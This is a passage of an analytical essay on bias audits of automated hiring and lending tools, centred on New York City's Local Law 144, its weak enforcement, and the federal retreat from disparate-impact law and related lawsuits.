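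The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint against the Bureau's rule, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), cites fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. The strongest part of that record is the 1976 Senate report's endorsement of *Griggs*, but judges who read statutes literally may give the report little weight because it is not part of the law's text.

The alliance filed the suit in Washington on May 27 with another nonprofit, Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The companies have a commercial interest because they sell statistical analysis and software to lenders. BLDS was also part of the Upstart monitoring team. The plaintiffs also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director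 was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

Critics also point out that the Bureau admitted it often lacked the data to estimate the rule's costs and benefits, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect. Two organizations filed another suit in October.

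Mortgage lenders still have a reason to search for alternatives, because the Fair Housing Act covers them. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, much now depends on the states. Under its consumer protection law, Massachusetts had argued that Earnest's use of the cohort default rate violated the federal credit act and was also an unfair practice in its own right. The new rule weakens the federal argument but leaves the claim of unfairness intact. Under the federal version of the unfairness test, a practice is unlawful only if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury it causes. *Algorithmic UDAP* proposes using that comparison to decide whether a lender should replace its model with a less harmful one.

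## Who pays for, publishes and enforces audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer decides whether its hiring tool needs a bias audit. If so, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, sees the result first and posts the summary on its own website. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so an employer with a low impact ratio has several chances to keep it from the public.

### Deciding whether the law applies

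Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output, so two employers can use the same model from the same vendor and only one may need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not apply to an employer as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. Applicants have no way to check whether managers play that role.

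*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments the city received in its last consultation on the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. People who knew how the law came about told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

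### Hiring an auditor

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who worked with the new law between July and December 2023, most of them auditors or consultants. They disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly.

The city's rules require auditors to be independent of the employer and the vendor. But many of the interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and two thought the fee itself could threaten an auditor's independence. Some early audits were apparently done by another department of the same employer, which the rules don't allow. In financial auditing, by contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

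There is an argument for auditors working more closely with clients, since one interviewee had to help clients manage their data better before a good audit was possible. But two of the consultants said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than audit work, and an auditor who hopes to sell that advice has a reason not to upset the client. The university team that audited pymetrics reduced this pressure by publishing its contract and taking its whole fee before it reported. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to do either.

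### Getting the data

The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor often has the data, and the law does not require it to share them. Interviewees described vendors who worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and nondisclosure agreements that blocked access. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and had to press hard for the records. Auditors often get only limited access, through a database or software interface that the vendor controls.

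The city also gives little guidance on which records to use. The same auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, and the study doesn't show how often anyone does. A reader of the published summary usually couldn't tell whether the records had been picked this way.

A client can influence the sample even if the auditor is honest. One interviewee said some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. If clients stop after a good first result but supply more data after a bad one, the extra data will correct some ratios that were low by chance but none that were high by chance. The published results will then make the tools look better, on average, than they are.

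Other clients had no demographic data. Some told auditors that their tools couldn't be biased because they had never collected applicants' race or sex. One client assumed that its applicants were half male and half female because the US population is. If an auditor made the same assumption about the people the tool selected, the impact ratio would be exactly 1, no matter whom the tool selected. Interviewees also said that auditors still guessed race and sex from names, although the city forbids it.

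Clients who received bad results often began by denying them. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, saying that clients first suggested they must have sent the wrong data. Some clients, though, benefited from the audit because it gave them a single document about the system and led more of their staff to discuss how the company should use AI.

### Why a bad result can cost more than silence

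A published ratio of 0.70 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but it can help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws. Neither the city nor the federal government protects an employer that publishes one. Failing to publish the ratio breaks the local law and carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year.

An invented example shows how the two risks compare. Suppose a discrimination lawsuit would cost an employer $2 million. If the employer posts no audit, it has a 1% chance of being sued this year and a 1% chance of being caught by the city and fined the full $547,500. Posting a low ratio raises the chance of a lawsuit to 5%, but posting a good one raises it only to 1.1%.

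| | Audit shows 0.70 | Audit shows 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lawsuit cost if it posts | $100,000 | $22,000 |
| Expected lawsuit cost if it doesn't | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected fine if it doesn't | $5,475 | $5,475 |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Posting |

An employer that considers only these costs will post the good audit and hide the bad one. The chance of a full fine would have to rise to about 15% for hiding the audit with the 0.70 ratio to cost as much as posting it.

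The amounts employers pay vary widely, and a lawsuit doesn't always cost more than a fine. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, which is less than New York City's maximum yearly fine. A fine that large matters to many employers if they expect the city to impose it.

An employer can also avoid the choice by never commissioning an audit. It saves the auditor's fee and has no bad result to hide, but it breaks the law if its tool is covered, and it never learns whether it is turning away good applicants.

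### Searching 391 employers

Soon after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information an ordinary applicant could find for their paper *Null Compliance* (2024). They recruited 155 Cornell University students to check a list of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching websites and job listings for a bias audit and for the notice that tells applicants about an automated tool. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't have seen a notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

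| | Employers | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages. The documents could be in a website's footer, a careers FAQ or a separate file, and students had trouble telling them apart from privacy notices and diversity reports. One employer posted an audit but added a long statement saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool.

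The 95% of employers without an audit on their websites haven't necessarily broken the law. Some might not use automated tools, might use one that the law doesn't cover, or might still be looking for an auditor. Others might have hidden the audit or never heard of the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't confirm or disprove that an employer is complying.

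The researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers to ask. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The other said that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the process that replaced them in New York was fairer.

The sample leans toward professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. But late starters alone probably don't explain the low number of audits, because a much longer web search a year later found audits from only 31 organizations in a city with many thousands of employers.

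### Are employers hiding bad audits?

After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios. Nine of the ratios were below 0.8, so about 98% met the four-fifths mark. The paper gives the often-quoted figure of 96% for audit reports, not for individual ratios.

Auditors interviewed by Groves's team said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, so results this good may not mean that the tools treat groups similarly. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed its audit from the web before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

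Withholding on this scale could greatly distort the public record. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 50 of the audits contain a low ratio, and 40 of those 50 employers don't publish. The public would see 60 audits, 10 of them with a low ratio. A researcher using the public audits would calculate that 17% of audited tools had a low ratio, when the true figure was 50%.

Some employers do publish bad results. In the larger collection from 2023 and 2024, just over half of the published audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Auditors' impressions may also be skewed, because they remember difficult clients or because low ratios in small groups are common by chance. Several auditors independently reported that some employers withhold audits, which is fairly strong evidence that it happens, but nobody has measured how many do.

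Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, no matter how much weight the employer gives its output. They also want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a public collection, which would make a missing audit much easier to spot. They suggest a minimum impact ratio, even though any number would be arbitrary. A minimum would give employers a reason to fix a tool, but if they had no protection from lawsuits, it could give them an even stronger reason to hide a failure.

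### What the state comptroller found

An employer that hides an audit runs little risk of a penalty unless the city looks for it. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. It called the system "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

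The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints but received only two about automated hiring tools in that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Before the findings came out, the department's commissioner at the time had told the City Council about the lack of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the commissioner said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach".

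The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Operators misrouted 75% of the test calls, so those calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt from the consultancy DCI, reports that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know that software rejected them, and those who do may not reach anyone who can investigate.

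City staff checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The violations are only potential because the state auditors didn't carry out full investigations. But city staff hadn't used the city's official workbook for such reviews or consulted the technologists available in another city office.

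Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have missed the most serious evasion, which is hiding an audit or never commissioning one. The city had taken the names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company on the list had already posted something. In the invented example, an employer with a bad result would do better to publish only if the chance of a full fine reached about 15%. A department that waits for complaints and checks only companies with published audits is unlikely to impose full fines that often.

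### The city's response

The department told the comptroller's office that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them properly, consult the city's technologists and check that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations, which could help it determine how much weight an employer really gives a score.

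But it refused to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified, although it might look at some, Timko and Schmidt report. The main weakness therefore remained, because silent employers would still attract attention only if someone complained.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale reports that the department has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. In an October speech ahead of a City Council hearing on AI, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The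 Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The tone differs markedly from that of the department's 2025 testimony.

A City Council bill introduced in May 2026, Intro 919, would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, as Harmalkar reports in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*. Its sponsor, Julie Won, cited the need for a complaint procedure. Bills in the state legislature would go further, covering tools even when managers have the main say and letting applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. If these bills became law, lawsuits could make it much more expensive for an employer not to publish an audit.

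### The federal retreat

While New York was under pressure to enforce its law, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory behind it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing or amending them (Executive Order 14281). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. Rejected job applicants can still sue under Title VII, because an executive order can't amend it.

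The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, went further in its opinion of June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The central argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so.
2. Nearly every job requirement has a worse effect on some racial group.
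3. An employer that could be liable for those effects will change its practices in order to change the racial results.
4. A change made for that reason is racial discrimination, even if the new practice appears neutral.

The opinion's main example is the firefighters' promotion exam that New Haven threw out. The office reads Title VII narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem. Under its reading, unequal results would be evidence that an employer may have discriminated intentionally, but would not be enough to establish liability. An employer would need only a rational business reason for a test, and the person complaining would have to show that an alternative was equally effective, including in cost.

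Under this reading, aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*, are presumptively related to the job. The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court ruled against the company without finding that it intended to discriminate.

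### Do pass marks cause race-based choices?

The opinion mainly criticizes the Uniform Guidelines for their validation requirements and doesn't mention the four-fifths rule. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that employers will change their results by race to avoid this work. The Guidelines don't require validation when a test has no adverse impact, but the office points out that an employer has to compare racial groups to find out whether it does. The same objection would apply to any bias audit.

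Measuring a disparity doesn't force employers to respond to it by race, though the concern about incentives is reasonable because some vendors already rebuild their models until the ratio reaches 0.8. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can keep it if the employer shows that high scorers do the job better. The employer can also remove a requirement unrelated to the job, which helps rejected applicants of every race. If validation is too expensive, simpler validation rules would reduce the pressure while still giving employers a reason to check that the tool works.

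Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact on similar grounds. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that civil rights law requires the same thing of any screening device, that it measure what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and Burrows considers disparate impact one of the few existing protections against this. She and the Justice Department disagree mainly about the second step of a lawsuit, when the employer has to respond. Burrows wants evidence that the test fits the job, while the Justice Department would presume that it does.

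The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion was published. The EEOC plans to rescind them and to end the yearly reports in which larger private employers count their workers by race and sex. Neither plan takes effect until the commission completes the formal steps.

Rescission could also make audits harder. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by race and sex. Without that provision, more employers might stop asking applicants their race and sex, and auditors would have even more applicants of unknown race. The workforce reports can't replace those records because they count employees and not rejected applicants, but investigators can use them to spot an unusual workforce.

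### What the retreat does to demand for audits

Federal policy now affects employers' willingness to audit in conflicting ways. If the EEOC won't pursue a disparate-impact case, publishing a ratio of 0.70 for black applicants is less risky than it was in 2023, which should make some employers more willing to comply with the New York law. But the same change removes a reason to test voluntarily, especially outside New York, because federal investigators are less likely to question an employer about a ratio it never measured.

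The federal opinion also creates a new risk for employers that act on an audit. Under the opinion, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Suppose an employer learns that its tool has a ratio of 0.70 and switches to one with a ratio of 0.90. Applicants who would have passed under the old tool might cite the audit as evidence that race motivated the switch. The employer would have a stronger defense if it could show that the new tool also predicted job performance better, or that the old one used an irrelevant requirement.

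Lawyers offer a partial solution by keeping the testing confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers work with outside counsel on a "privileged review" of their existing audits, to find and fix gaps before a regulator does. Attorney-client privilege can keep legal advice out of the other side's hands in a lawsuit. This gives employers a safer way to look for problems, but outsiders learn nothing from it. The most thorough tests may therefore stay private, with only the legally required results appearing in the published audit.

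### State and European rules

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Under California rules in force since October 2025, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence in discrimination claims over automated hiring tools. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep the data from these tools for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described employers' obligations there as increasingly complex.

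California's approach changes the employer's incentives in the invented example. An employer that doesn't test its system loses evidence it could have used in its defense, and one that finds and fixes a problem can show the court that it did. A careless test is weaker evidence than a thorough one, so employers have a reason to pay for quality. Under the New York law, a weak audit meets the requirement just as a demanding one does, and is less likely to produce an embarrassing number.

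New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules for employment and lending in December 2025. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that placed duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, but later postponed it.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software and most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for possible biases and keep technical documentation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Unlike New York's law, the Act puts the duty on the company with the best access to the model. But it doesn't require an independent auditor, and developers of hiring and credit systems generally assess their own compliance.

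### Discovery in *Mobley v. Workday*

Lawsuits can expose records that an employer or vendor would not otherwise publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and received rejections, sometimes within hours. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools.

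In May 2025, the judge let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That ruling didn't decide whether the software was biased. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, so the group could be very large.

The age claim is less exposed to the federal retreat than a claim about race would be, because it rests on a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel said it was not addressing disparate impact under that law. New York's required audit doesn't cover age, so a vendor could publish excellent ratios by race and sex every year without producing any evidence on Mobley's main claim.

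In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant records from the other, the plaintiffs can seek information that no published audit contains. In July 2025, the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. With applicants' ages, scores and outcomes for each employer, an expert for the plaintiffs could calculate selection rates job by job and test a feature for age bias, even if Workday had never done so.
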